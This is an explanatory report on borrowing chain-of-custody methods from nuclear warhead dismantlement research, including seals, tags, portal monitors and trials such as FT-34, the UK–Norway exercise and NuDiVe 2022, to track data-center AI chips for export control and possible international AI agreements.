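# Tracking AI chips with chain-of-custody methods from warhead dismantlement research

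## What is a chain of custody, and why would anyone want one for AI chips?

A chain of custody is an unbroken, checkable record that an item is the one its holder declared, and that nobody has swapped, opened or moved it without notice. Police keep such a record for evidence on its way to court. Nuclear weapons laboratories have spent decades working out how to keep one for a warhead on its way to dismantlement. In the last few years, AI policy writers have proposed one for AI chips, the high-end data-center processors used to train and run large AI models.

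*Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*, a guide from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, divides chain of custody into three parts: establishing that an item is authentic, tracking it between facilities, and confirming that nobody has altered it. All such work uses tags and seals. A tag is any natural or added feature that identifies a particular item, and the simplest example is a serial number. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container or door. It doesn't have to keep anyone out, but it must leave permanent and unambiguous evidence of entry.

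### The dismantlement problem

Suppose two states agree to cut their arsenals, and one of them promises to dismantle a particular warhead. The state that holds the warhead is called the host, the party that checks is the inspector, and the warhead is an accountable item, meaning an item that the agreement counts and tracks. The host has to show that it dismantled the declared warhead, but the inspector must not learn how the warhead is built. The host has its own reasons for secrecy, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), the US agency that runs the weapons laboratories, points out that states are also obliged under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to disclose information that could help others make a bomb.

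*Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a history of inspection exercises since the 1960s by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, treats the balance between inspector confidence and warhead secrecy as the subject's running theme. The American agency drew much the same lesson from its joint work with Britain between 2000 and 2015, which included tests on actual warheads. An inspector needs enough data to confirm a declaration, and a host needs assurance that its most sensitive information stays protected.

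The UK government divides the inspector's task into getting access to the item and the facilities, confirming that the item is what the host declared, and maintaining custody of it through dismantlement. Custody makes up for the limits on access. Krementz, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Boundary-Based Approach to Chain of Custody*, a paper from a joint working group of American and British laboratories, write that hosts have traditionally kept inspectors out of any room where technicians open the container or the weapon itself. Inspectors therefore can't see the most important work and have to infer what happened from what went into the room and what came out.

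A host could cheat in two basic ways. Diversion is the secret removal of a declared item from where it is supposed to be, such as moving a warhead from its storage bunker back into a hidden arsenal. Substitution is putting a fake or different item where the declared one should be, so that technicians dismantle a mock-up while the real weapon survives elsewhere. The two work best together, because a missing item would reveal the diversion unless a good fake took its place. In *Supporting Technology for Chain of Custody of Nuclear Weapons and Materials*, Bunch, Jones, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2014) call preventing diversion throughout the process a fundamental challenge for any disarmament regime.

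Even with a perfect instrument, inspectors can't verify that a warhead was dismantled if they lose track of it after measuring it. Suppose they confirm on Monday that a container holds a genuine warhead. On Tuesday a truck takes the container to another building while nobody watches. On Thursday the host hands over a box of plutonium and says it came from that warhead. The inspectors may be able to confirm that the box holds plutonium, but they can't tell whether it came from the warhead. The host could have driven the warhead away on Tuesday and filled the box from its ordinary stocks.

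According to a working paper that the United Nations circulated before the 2005 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors need confidence that the outputs of dismantlement came from the items they authenticated as weapons at the start. The paper's term for what provides this confidence is "continuous knowledge". A single gap in that knowledge breaks the link to the original authentication, and inspectors cannot repeat their measurement after dismantlement because the object they measured no longer exists.

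A chain of custody can also save inspectors work. In civil nuclear safeguards, the inspections that keep track of uranium and plutonium in power programs, measuring material is complicated and slow. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, describes tags, seals and cameras as a way for inspectors to avoid measuring the same material twice, since these tools let them verify that nothing has changed between visits. The same reasoning should apply to any item that takes a lot of work to identify and is likely to stay in one place for long periods, including many AI chips.

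Chain of custody detects cheating but does little to prevent it. Krementz and colleagues describe its purpose as revealing undeclared access to an item or undeclared movement of it, and they list concerns on each side that any scheme has to address. The host worries that inspectors will learn too much, touch the items, or interfere with safety rules and daily work. The inspector worries that the host will open, move or modify the items, or tamper with the inspection equipment. No treaty has yet tested such a scheme, because none has required a state to prove to another that it dismantled a warhead. The laboratories' work is still preparation for possible future agreements.

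### The AI chip as a physical object

An AI chip is a set of nested objects, and a custody scheme has to choose which of them to follow. The innermost is the die, a thin piece of silicon that carries the processor's circuits. Nvidia's H100, which the industry uses as a unit of computing power, has a die of 814 square millimeters, about the area of a large postage stamp. A packaging plant joins the die to stacks of fast memory on a common base, and the resulting package is the AI chip proper. Separating the memory from the processor would in practice ruin both, so the package is the natural thing to count.

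Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates packaging, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. This concentration helps a custody scheme because nearly every frontier chip starts in one of a handful of buildings, where an inspector could identify it before it could go missing.

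After packaging, the manufacturer mounts the chip on a module, a circuit board small enough to fit in a briefcase. A typical server holds eight modules and weighs more than 100 kilograms. Nvidia's newer systems put 72 of its processors into a single rack, which weighs more than a ton. A module sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so a full rack costs millions. Custody is harder to maintain for modules than for racks. It would be hard to take a rack out of a building unnoticed, but a technician with ordinary tools can remove a single module, and has good reason to whenever a chip fails.

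Koopmanschap and Barten equate a 10-megawatt data center with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers if the chips were all H100s. By the same ratio, a one-gigawatt site would hold about a million H100-equivalents. A site with newer chips would hold fewer physical chips, because each does the work of several H100s. They also cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

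### Why states want to know where the chips are

Export control is the reason that already has legal force. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the rules have shifted repeatedly. In January, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In November the bureau tightened other export rules. Its new rule, as summarized in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), requires a license for chips going to any data center in the world that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other restricted countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the output of 760 H100s.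 Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now need licenses, with some exceptions.

Under the November rule, chips already installed in a foreign data center can need a new authorization if the data center changes whom it serves. The regulator therefore has an interest in a chip long after it crosses the border, but the license application, like Monday's measurement of the warhead, captures only a single moment. A license for a data center in Malaysia means little if the chips leave Malaysia the next month. Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) reports that members of Congress want location checks because they worry that chips reach China after a lawful first sale.

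The other reason is to help verify a future agreement between states to limit AI development, which some researchers want but which does not yet exist. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialized chips, so the chips are the obvious thing to inspect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a strict draft agreement under which parties would accept continuous on-site verification of how they use the chips at declared sites. Wherever inspectors could not rule out prohibited uses, the hardware would have to stay switched off under observation. Milder agreements would need less verification, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on whether states can tell if others comply. Inspectors cannot check how a chip is used without knowing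 where it is.

Chain of custody would cover only part of what a treaty needs. Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcement into three tasks: making sure monitored facilities follow the rules, bringing every new chip into a monitored facility, and finding chips that are already hidden. Custody from the factory onward addresses the second. If it worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. That search would still be difficult. Epoch AI, looking only for large facilities and relying on public sources, located sites housing 15 percent of the world's frontier chips. It could name the owning company for 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, and it attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

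Even a flawless chain of custody misses undeclared items, because it begins with a declaration and follows only what someone declared. Nuclear history suggests taking this gap seriously. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how an early system of international nuclear inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The weapon programs it missed were exposed by other means or abandoned by their governments before any produced a bomb.

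A further objection is that AI developers keep getting more out of each chip, so dangerous projects need fewer chips and tracking large stocks matters less. Koopmanschap and Barten answer that tracking follows individual chips, so it does not fail at any particular cluster size. They concede that a smaller project makes theft in transit easier, because a thief needs fewer chips. Their answer seems right, but it makes the quality of custody during shipment more important than it looks when the worry is a cluster of 100,000 chips.

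A treaty also needs stronger custody than export controls do. Under export controls, the holder is usually a company, which may be careless or complicit but is unlikely to make sophisticated forgeries, so the main danger is diversion. Under a treaty, the holder could be a state with a semiconductor industry and an intelligence service. Substitution is then a serious possibility, and a printed serial number offers little protection against it.

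### How far the idea has got

Baker proposes a chain of custody for chips and sketches how inspectors could verify a state's declared chip holdings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also propose custody for chips. All eight enforcement proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include related ideas. Seven include a chip registry, a database of where each chip is, and the eighth includes tracking chip production.

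The term is used more loosely for chips than for warheads. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a chain of custody is a paper trail showing who is responsible for each chip, so that the last holder is blamed if one goes missing, with random audits to check the records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise would have firms document the transfer and storage of components. A weapons laboratory would treat such documents as the host's declaration, which a chain of custody is meant to check. Audited paperwork may be enough to deter a reseller from diverting chips, but it would not satisfy an inspector who suspected the host government of falsifying it.

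Governments have moved toward tracking chips but have not adopted chain of custody in the stricter sense. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would go further. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expects that it could require exporters to use on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. A draft that the House Rules Committee posted in July 2025 allowed physical mechanisms, as well as "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. This would have left room for seals and tags, though the draft did not mention them. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defense package. It had not yet become law.

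Nvidia and other companies had earlier argued, through an industry group, that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports which chips a provider has and where they are, and that it would check customer sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 processors, which is about half a percent of Epoch AI's worldwide count. Such software works only when chips are installed and running, so it cannot show what happened to a crate in a warehouse. Seals and tags were designed for that part of the journey.

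No national laboratory appears to have published a trial of warhead custody methods on AI chips. Estimates of how well those methods would work on chips therefore have to rely on the warhead exercises and on what is known about marking, sealing and counting other valuable goods.

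## How do weapons laboratories keep custody of a warhead, and what have trials shown?

A warhead can spend years in storage, travel between several sites and then take from five days to three weeks to dismantle. No single device can track it throughout. A seal works only while its container stays shut, and a camera over a bunker can't monitor a warhead after a truck takes it away. American and British laboratories therefore divide the warhead's path into short processes and work out how an inspector would notice cheating in each one. Krementz and colleagues call this the boundary-based approach, and their working group revised it in 2023.

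### The boundary-based approach, step by step

Planners first list what the custody system must achieve and what it must not disturb. Some of these requirements come from the treaty and others from the facility's own rules. The host may forbid whole classes of equipment on safety grounds, and an inspector who worries that the item could be taken out by a particular route may ask to check the building against its design. A mistake at this stage becomes more damaging with each later step. The planners then list the "processes of interest", which are all the operations in which the host could move, open or swap the accountable item.

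The third step is to sort those processes by what happens to the item. In a static process nothing changes, as when a warhead sits in its container in storage. In a transit process the container moves but stays closed. In a dynamic process technicians change the container, the warhead or both, without moving them elsewhere. The working group further divides dynamic processes by whether technicians change only the container, remove non-nuclear parts, or remove the nuclear material.

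Fourth, the planners identify the boundaries that separate the item from everything outside. These can be physical barriers or just lines, and many already exist, such as the walls of a storage building. Last, they assign custody measures to the openings and weak points of each boundary. The categories of process, boundary and measure correspond roughly as follows.

| Process | What changes | Typical boundary | Typical measures |
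|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Nothing | Room, building or fence | Locks, seals, alarmed doors, guards, video |
| Transit | Location | Container, vehicle or trailer | Locks, seals, an inspector's line of sight |
| Dynamic | Container, parts or both | A monitored line, alone or combined with walls | Video, portal monitors, radiation measurements |

A portal monitor is a detector at a doorway or gate that checks whatever passes through. It suits dynamic processes, where the door cannot be sealed because people and tools have to come and go during the work.

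Krementz and colleagues note that their categories may fit operations other than dismantlement. Work with AI chips would fit them fairly easily. Running a server in its rack would be a static process, moving a crate of servers by truck would be a transit process, and replacing a failed module would be a dynamic process. This mapping is an inference, since the working group designed the categories with only warheads in mind.

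### Why disassembly is the hard part

Static processes are the easiest to monitor, because inspectors can seal a whole building and stay out of sensitive areas. During transit, they can still rely on a sealed container. During disassembly, they can't, because technicians have to remove the seal to start work. One object goes in and several come out, in different containers, while the inspectors wait outside.

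Inspectors can treat the whole room as the container. They search it beforehand for hidden nuclear material and undeclared exits, and check the warhead's seal and radiation signature at the door. While the technicians work, detectors outside check everything that leaves. Afterwards the inspectors measure the containers that the host says hold nuclear material, confirm that the other containers hold none, and search the room again. If the room was empty of nuclear material before and after, and none left except in the declared containers, then the material in those containers must have come from the object that went in. The reasoning is sound, but it would fail if there were a cavity behind a wall, a door without a camera, or a box with enough shielding to fool the detector. The procedure also can't show that the object was a real warhead to begin with.

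Krementz and colleagues tested their planning method on what they call a "plant within a plant", where the host uses walls or monitored lines to separate a disassembly area from the rest of a weapons plant. Inspectors may enter this area, but not the rooms where technicians take weapons apart or the parts of the plant outside the treaty. The working group assumed the host would use the area only for dismantlement, and it left ordinary weapons production out of the study. Its diagram follows the warhead from process to process, marks the rooms off limits to inspectors and their equipment, and shows where inspectors apply, check and remove each measure.

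In outline, the warhead arrives in a sealed container, which serves as a transit boundary. It waits in a locked staging room, which adds a static boundary around the container. Inspectors check the container's seal one last time at the door of the disassembly room, then rely on the room and the detectors around it. When the nuclear parts come out, inspectors seal them in a new container, and custody rests on a transit boundary again. Custody is weakest at the handovers between boundaries. The next boundary must already be in place when the previous one ends, because a gap of a few minutes could break custody even after months of secure storage.

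The working group found that mapping the process while arguing about measures caused confusion, so it recommends finishing the map first. Drawings of the containment layers available at each step helped the group choose measures. The group deliberately left out specific technologies and presents the method as one possible way to plan monitoring. The case study supports the claim that planners can lay out custody around a closed room in an orderly way, but it provides no evidence about how often a cheating host would get caught.

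### The 1997 options and the price of portal monitoring

A similar cordon appeared in an American study a quarter of a century earlier. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in Helsinki in March 1997 that their next arms treaty, START III, should cover the destruction of warheads. The US government had already asked its laboratories how an inspector could check that warheads had been destroyed, and the Department of Energy's *Transparency and Verification Options* (1997) set out their answer. The study concentrated on the Pantex plant in Texas, the only active American dismantlement plant. Pantex stores warheads in Zone 4 until technicians dismantle them in Zone 12.

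The study group compared four levels of monitoring, which *Warhead Dismantlement Monitoring Options*, a chapter of the same study, describes in detail.

The lightest option covers storage. The host declares the bar code, seal number, serial number and exact location of every warhead awaiting dismantlement, and of every plutonium core, or "pit", that technicians have removed. Inspectors measure radiation from containers they choose at random and put cameras on the bunkers. They follow each warhead to the gate of Zone 12 and resume tracking there when the parts come out. A few random measurements give only modest confidence at first, but confidence grows with each inspection.

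A stricter regime adds continuous portal and perimeter monitoring around part of Zone 12. Inspectors search that part once, at the start, so that the host can't have a stock of components already stored there. The host then channels all traffic through a few checkpoints and fences or seals the rest of the perimeter. Inspectors may examine every person and vehicle at the checkpoints, or only a random selection. Random checks disrupt the plant less but give less assurance. The group rejected a perimeter around the whole zone as extremely intrusive, because inspectors would have needed the right to search everything going in or out, including traffic connected with weapons that the United States was keeping.

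The remaining regimes have no perimeter. In one, inspectors escort each warhead to the door of its dismantlement room, search the room before and after the work, and measure what comes out. In the other, they also watch the dismantlement, in person or by camera.

The group rated each regime twice, once for inspections limited to lower-level classified information and once for inspections in which the two states also shared weapon-design data.

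| Regime | Confidence (limited / design data) | Risk to secrets (limited / design data) | Cost before first inspection | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage only | Low / moderate | Low / low to moderate | $2.5 million | $0.12 million per inspection |
| Storage plus portal and perimeter | Moderate / high | Low to moderate / moderate | $12 million | $5.5 million a year |
| Storage plus custody to the room door | Moderate / moderate to high | Moderate / moderate to high | $6.5 million | $0.2 million per inspection |
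| Custody to the room plus watching the work | Moderate / high | High / high | $6.5 million | $0.2 million per inspection |

Watching the technicians was rated as giving no more confidence than guarding the perimeter, and it put far more secrets at risk. This is the best argument for monitoring a closed room from outside, though inspectors then have to live at the site. For $5.5 million a year, the host could receive about 27 routine inspections under either of the regimes without a perimeter. The figures are rough planning estimates for a single plant, and the ratings are expert judgments. The group asked for a quantitative analysis.

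The comparison also rests on the assumption that the object arriving at Pantex is a warhead, which the group considered "much more difficult" to establish. It suggested starting custody earlier, at a military depot or even when the warhead leaves its missile, and matching the warhead's radiation signature with those of its parts.

### Custody over a warhead's working life

Starting earlier is also difficult, because warheads in service are moved. *Warhead Monitoring* (Rhoades and DeLand, 2011), a Sandia National Laboratories study, describes the routine activities that disrupt custody. For example, when a warhead on a land-based missile needs replacing, staff take a stored warhead out of its container, prepare it, drive it to the silo and mount it. The warhead it replaced goes back for repair. The stored warhead has then left the monitoring regime, and the one it replaced may not enter it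 until the inspectors' next visit.

A few warheads a year could leave and re-enter monitoring this way without much harm. Life-extension programs are a bigger problem because every warhead of a given type travels to Pantex, where technicians may take it apart and fit new components, and inspectors may not see it again for many months. Even a stock check by the host's own military can break custody if someone has to open a container. A small number of warheads never come back, because the host takes them apart for analysis or destroys them, without their nuclear components, in flight tests. The monitoring regime has to account for each loss. A sensor on a warhead container also has to pass strict safety reviews, and it must not get in the way when staff lift the container or tie it down in a truck.

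Data centers have a milder version of this problem. A custody scheme designed for chips that stay in their racks would raise a false alarm whenever an operator repaired, replaced or resold one.

Sandia National Laboratories' *End to End Warhead Monitoring* (2013) describes an attempt to design monitoring for every stage from initial identification through storage, maintenance and transport to dismantlement. It quotes a government goal of having the tools ready for field demonstrations by 2016. Rhoades and DeLand had written earlier that policymakers had not yet agreed on what warhead monitoring or a warhead chain of custody meant, so each designer was guessing at the requirements.

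*Mapping and Evaluation of Technologies for Maintaining Chain of Custody* (Weeks, Poland and Krementz, 2016) describes a study of how much the choice of equipment matters. In fiscal year 2015, a team led by the Savannah River National Laboratory designed three custody regimes for the same imaginary dismantlement and compared them on paper. The team included experts from six American laboratories and plants and the nuclear security agency, with help from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The first regime could use only equipment already approved under the START and New START treaties, the second could use anything ready for the field, and the third could add equipment the team expected to be ready within five years. The team assessed each regime against common criteria, weighing verification against certification, cost and disruption, and used the gaps in one to improve the next. The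 main product was advice to the nuclear security agency on which technologies to develop.

The 1997 study anticipated a START III treaty, but it never came about, and no other treaty has required warhead custody. Cliff and colleagues point out that demand for verification has risen and fallen. START had elaborate provisions in 1991, the Moscow treaty of 2002 had none, and New START brought back strict inspections in 2010. New START limited deployed strategic warheads and let inspectors count those on a chosen missile, but it had no rule for tracking a warhead after its removal. Just as it took effect, Rhoades and DeLand wrote of warheads as accountable items in "the next treaty". No such treaty followed, and New START's term ended in February 2026.

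### Real weapons and planned cheating in 1967

The oldest trial also comes closest to measuring how well inspectors detect cheating. From June to October 1967, the US Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency ran Field Test FT-34, which Cliff and colleagues reconstruct from declassified reports. American officers played foreign inspectors at four nuclear plants. The organizers gave them 40 real weapons due for retirement, mixed with 32 fakes. Inspectors had to stay outside during disassembly, search the buildings before and after, and compare the weight of what went in with the weight of what came out.

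The organizers tested four levels of inspector access. At the lowest, inspectors could look at the outside of a weapon, weigh it and measure it, and they judged correctly whether it was real 48 percent of the time. The test's final report concluded that many of these answers were guesses. Inspectors who could also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters were right 68 percent of the time. Cameras and better radiation instruments raised the figure to 75 percent, and X-ray plates raised it to 80 percent. The number of classified facts exposed also rose with each level, from 34 to 41 to 60, and then nearly doubled to 112 when X-ray plates were added.

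The organizers also tampered with the laboratory tests of the recovered uranium and plutonium. At one plant they adjusted an instrument remotely so that samples appeared richer in weapons-grade uranium than they were. Inspectors caught 7 of 187 such attempts, mostly because equipment malfunctioned or plant staff made mistakes. Three professional chemists, given full hands-on access, caught none of the 12 aimed at them. The final report concluded that inspectors need complete control of the equipment, preferably in their own laboratories. It also recommended a single, specially built site, similar to the later plant within a plant.

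FT-34 mostly tested whether inspectors could recognize a fake and verify a material. Its poor results are one reason custody is attractive, because inspectors who never lose track of an item need to recognize it only once. The 1967 figures are still a reason for caution about later exercises, in which everyone relied on equipment supplied or operated by the host.

### The UK–Norway exercise

Four decades later, Britain and Norway rehearsed the whole sequence with a dummy bomb. Their paper *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010) describes a visit in June 2009 to a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. The two countries swapped roles to reduce the risk of passing on weapons knowledge. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear state that had promised to dismantle its last ten bombs, and Britain played the inspectors of "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons. The dummy contained radioactive cobalt-60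 in place of plutonium.

Technicians took several days to dismantle one bomb. They presented the item to the inspectors in a sealed container at agreed points, used a different container at each stage, and locked the item in an interim store every night. The inspectors had the rooms swept for radiation before work started, and had everyone and everything checked on the way in and out. Adhesive seals on possible exits each carried a random pattern of glitter, which the inspectors photographed and later compared by eye. A detector checked for the declared material, using an information barrier (electronics that reduce the measurement to a green or red light). Host staff carried out all measurements and sealing under the inspectors' supervision, with equipment the host supplied.

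The light turned green all four times, and the inspectors reported with a high degree of confidence that the declared objects had moved through the declared process. They also found many problems that would worry a real inspector. Some seals began to peel off the painted walls. The vehicles were almost impossible to seal to the inspectors' satisfaction, and applying and checking so many seals took a lot of time. The host had covered some tools with shrouds to protect secrets, and tools the technicians needed could not be sealed, so a shroud might have hidden a shielded container. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

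The participants also identified several moments when the host might have diverted material. They thought a real host might not risk it, because the opportunities were hard to predict and unlikely to recur. That may be true of a host that improvises, but a state that had designed the building would know in advance where its opportunities were. The cameras and the checks for tampering with host-supplied equipment existed only on paper. No measure could show that the object was a bomb of the declared type, which the two governments call the "initialisation problem". The governments still concluded that custody to a high degree of confidence should be possible once the technology matures.

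### LETTERPRESS

Britain and Norway later joined the United States and Sweden in a partnership called the Quad. Its first joint project, according to *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (2019), was a role-playing inspection in the field. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) places it at RAF Honington, a former British nuclear weapons base, which was a more realistic setting than the mock-up laboratory used in Norway. Sandia National Laboratories' *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS* (2016) lists the available technology and gives the aim as a repeatable exercise in representative buildings, with items that resemble treaty items but reveal nothing useful to a bomb-maker. Repeatability would matter because a single success with friendly players shows little about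 a custody scheme, and running the same scenario many times with different hosts could begin to produce a detection rate.

### NuDiVe and the unswept room

Germany and France organized the most thoroughly documented trials, under the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group that includes states with and without nuclear weapons. *Moving From Paper To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck and colleagues, 2020) describes the first Nuclear Disarmament Verification exercise, or NuDiVe, held in September 2019 at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research center. About 30 experts from 13 countries took part, according to the Global Partnership's *NuDiVe 2022 exercise*. That first round concentrated on procedures, and the organizers repeated the exercise in April 2022 with more advanced instruments.

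*Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes a fictional state, Ipindovia, that had agreed to cut its arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 500. Inspectors came to watch it dismantle one. The stand-in for the warhead contained californium and barium, which together gave off radiation resembling that of about 50 grams of plutonium. Universität Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022) announced seven inspectors and seven hosts. The two teams stayed in different hotels and ate at separate tables. The hosts handled the equipment while the inspectors told them what to do and watched.

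Several layers of equipment supported custody:

- A portal monitor could detect 50 grams or more of plutonium, provided nobody had shielded it heavily.
- Five cameras watched each other as well as the rooms, and a special camera that makes images from gamma rays looked for hidden radioactive material.
- Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System recorded a radiation "template" of an item so that inspectors could later confirm it was the same one.
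- An electronic seal with a loop of optical fiber recorded the time of every opening. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies heavily on the same seal in civil inspections.

Photographs and video left the controlled area with a digital fingerprint so inspectors could detect later changes. The organizers also wrote very detailed procedures and warned that participants who improvised risked breaking the chain of custody.

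On the third day of the exercise, after technicians had dismantled the item and put the simulated nuclear material in its container, a host and an inspector departed from the sealing procedure. The procedure required the electronic seal to be applied in the dismantlement room, but the hosts refused the inspectors entry on security grounds, according to the inspectors' report in the *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*. The inspectors were willing to apply the seal in the measurement room, which they had already swept for radiation. Instead, a host told an inspector to bring the container into the equipment room, because the seal's computer was there and couldn't be moved. The inspector agreed without consulting a colleague.

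Nobody had searched the equipment room or sealed its possible exits, because nuclear material was never supposed to go there. The hosts pointed out that the container had passed through the portal monitor, that an inspector had kept it in view, and that a camera covered the room. When the inspectors checked the recording, parts were missing because of technical faults. On the last day they declined to call the dismantlement verified. The hosts blamed a misunderstanding about laptops, accepted part of the fault, and insisted that nobody could have diverted anything.

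The hosts were probably right about the facts, but the inspectors were still right to refuse. An unsearched room could hold an identical container or a second exit, and a glance across the room can't rule out either. The template system couldn't settle the matter because inspectors had taken a template of the whole warhead before dismantlement but recorded the first template of the separated material only afterwards, so they had nothing earlier to compare it with. No measurement in the exercise could restore custody of the material once it had lapsed.

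The failure happened during a handover, when the dismantlement room no longer served as the boundary and the seal had not yet replaced it. The portal monitor and the seal worked as intended, but communication broke down, one person made a decision alone, and the backup recording had gaps. The host appeared to be honest but ended the week without verification, so strict custody can leave honest parties unverified as well as cheats.

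Smaller problems had slowed the work all week. Inspectors overheated in their protective suits and feared that someone would collapse. A host moved a camera without being told, and inspectors had to reposition and reseal some of the equipment. The host team struggled with its walkie-talkies and switched to WhatsApp. At one point as many as six hosts surrounded an inspector who was applying a seal. Sealing took longer than planned even though the scenario assumed that earlier inspections had left the portal monitor, the cameras and some seals in place.

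NuDiVe 2022 may still be the fullest public trial of warhead custody, but it left large parts of the problem untested. The organizers skipped the removal of the high explosives because they had no building in which to simulate it, although the United States defines dismantlement as the separation of the explosives from the nuclear core. Like the exercise in Norway, NuDiVe followed one item for less than a week, so neither trial showed how seals, staff or record-keeping hold up over years or across thousands of items. NuDiVe also stayed inside one building. Two months later the partnership took up transport and long-term storage in Brussels, with more than 50 participants from 19 countries (NTI, 2022), but that was a tabletop exercise, which players talk through without handling any equipment. *Disarmament inspections in virtual reality* (Hebel, Kuhr and colleagues, 2022) describes a virtual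 reconstruction of NuDiVe, which could make rehearsals cheaper but can't reveal physical problems such as a seal peeling off a painted wall.

In March 2023, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran a field exercise at Menzingen, Switzerland, to test whether inspectors could confirm that nuclear weapons were absent from a site. According to UNIDIR (2023), the instruments correctly found nothing in an empty container and flagged an anomaly in one that held depleted uranium. The exercise also used four satellite images from a single day to test whether the inspectors' partners could monitor a lockdown of the site from space. The exercise supports a kind of disarmament in which states keep warheads apart from their missiles and inspectors check that the missile sites hold none. Inspectors who only have to confirm that a site holds no warheads do not need a chain of custody, because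 they have no item to follow.

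## How can one chip be told from every other?

Seals and guarded doors help only if inspectors can tell on each visit whether an object is the one they saw last time or a substitute. This is hard with chips because factories make large numbers of them to a single design. A broken chip looks the same from the outside as a working one of the same model, so it could be left in its place. Inspectors therefore need a unique identifier, which is a mark, property or secret key that distinguishes one item from all others and is hard to copy.

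### What an identifier has to do

Fetter and Garwin, in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, a 1989 study of how inspectors could count tanks, missiles and even soldiers, set nine requirements for a tag. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, were still using the list 28 years later. In short form:

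1. Nobody can copy the tag without detection.
2. Nobody can fool the reader into registering a valid tag where there is none, for instance by relaying signals to a genuine tag somewhere else.
3. Nobody can move the tag to another item unnoticed.
4. The tag does not help the inspecting state locate weapons in real time.
5. It reveals only what verification requires.
6. It is very reliable and rarely raises a false alarm, because frequent alarms erode trust and give a cheat cover.
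7. Its size and power use do not impair the item.
8. It survives every environment the item meets, along with some deliberate abuse.
9. It is cheap, costing perhaps a few percent of the item's price.

Fetter and Garwin included the fourth requirement because an attacker's weapons could home in on a transmitting tag. It matters less for chips because export regulators want to know where the chips are, though a state might still refuse to give a rival a live map of its data centers. The ninth is easy to meet, since a few percent of a module's price is at least a few hundred dollars.

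A tag also has to go on the right part. Fetter and Garwin note that a tag on a tank's fender is useless even if nobody can remove it, because the host could unbolt the fender and use it to pass one tank after another through inspection. They preferred the turret, which represents much of the tank's value and is hard to remove or hide. The equivalent part of an AI chip is the package. A tag on the heat sink, the module's circuit board or the server's case could be moved to another chip along with that part.

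### A mark that is hard to copy

In the early 1990s, Sandia built a tag for missiles that a hostile state might hold for years. In *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, Tolk bases the design on four principles from his colleague Don Bauder. Anyone with the same technology can duplicate a pattern made to a specified design, as counterfeiters had just done with credit-card holograms. Forgers can also duplicate any surface feature and any two-dimensional pattern, however complicated. A random three-dimensional pattern is the hardest to copy.

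To make the tag, a technician mixes crushed hematite, a mineral with flat shiny facets, into a clear adhesive and paints it onto the item. The particles are about 80 micrometers across, and the adhesive fixes them at random positions and angles as it hardens. An inspector attaches a reader that photographs the patch lit from four different angles. Only facets within about one degree of the right tilt reflect light into the camera, so each angle produces a different pattern of bright dots. On the next visit, the inspector photographs the patch the same way, and a computer aligns the new pictures with the old ones and measures how much they differ.

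A forger would have to place thousands of particles at the right position and tilt. A thief could not peel the tag off intact, because the adhesive grips the surface so hard that the tag crumbles. Tolk reports that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a properly designed tag, although that judgment comes from the laboratory that invented it. He also admits that experienced operators, who could match prints by eye very reliably, would be worse than computers at catching the small shifts in a careful forgery.

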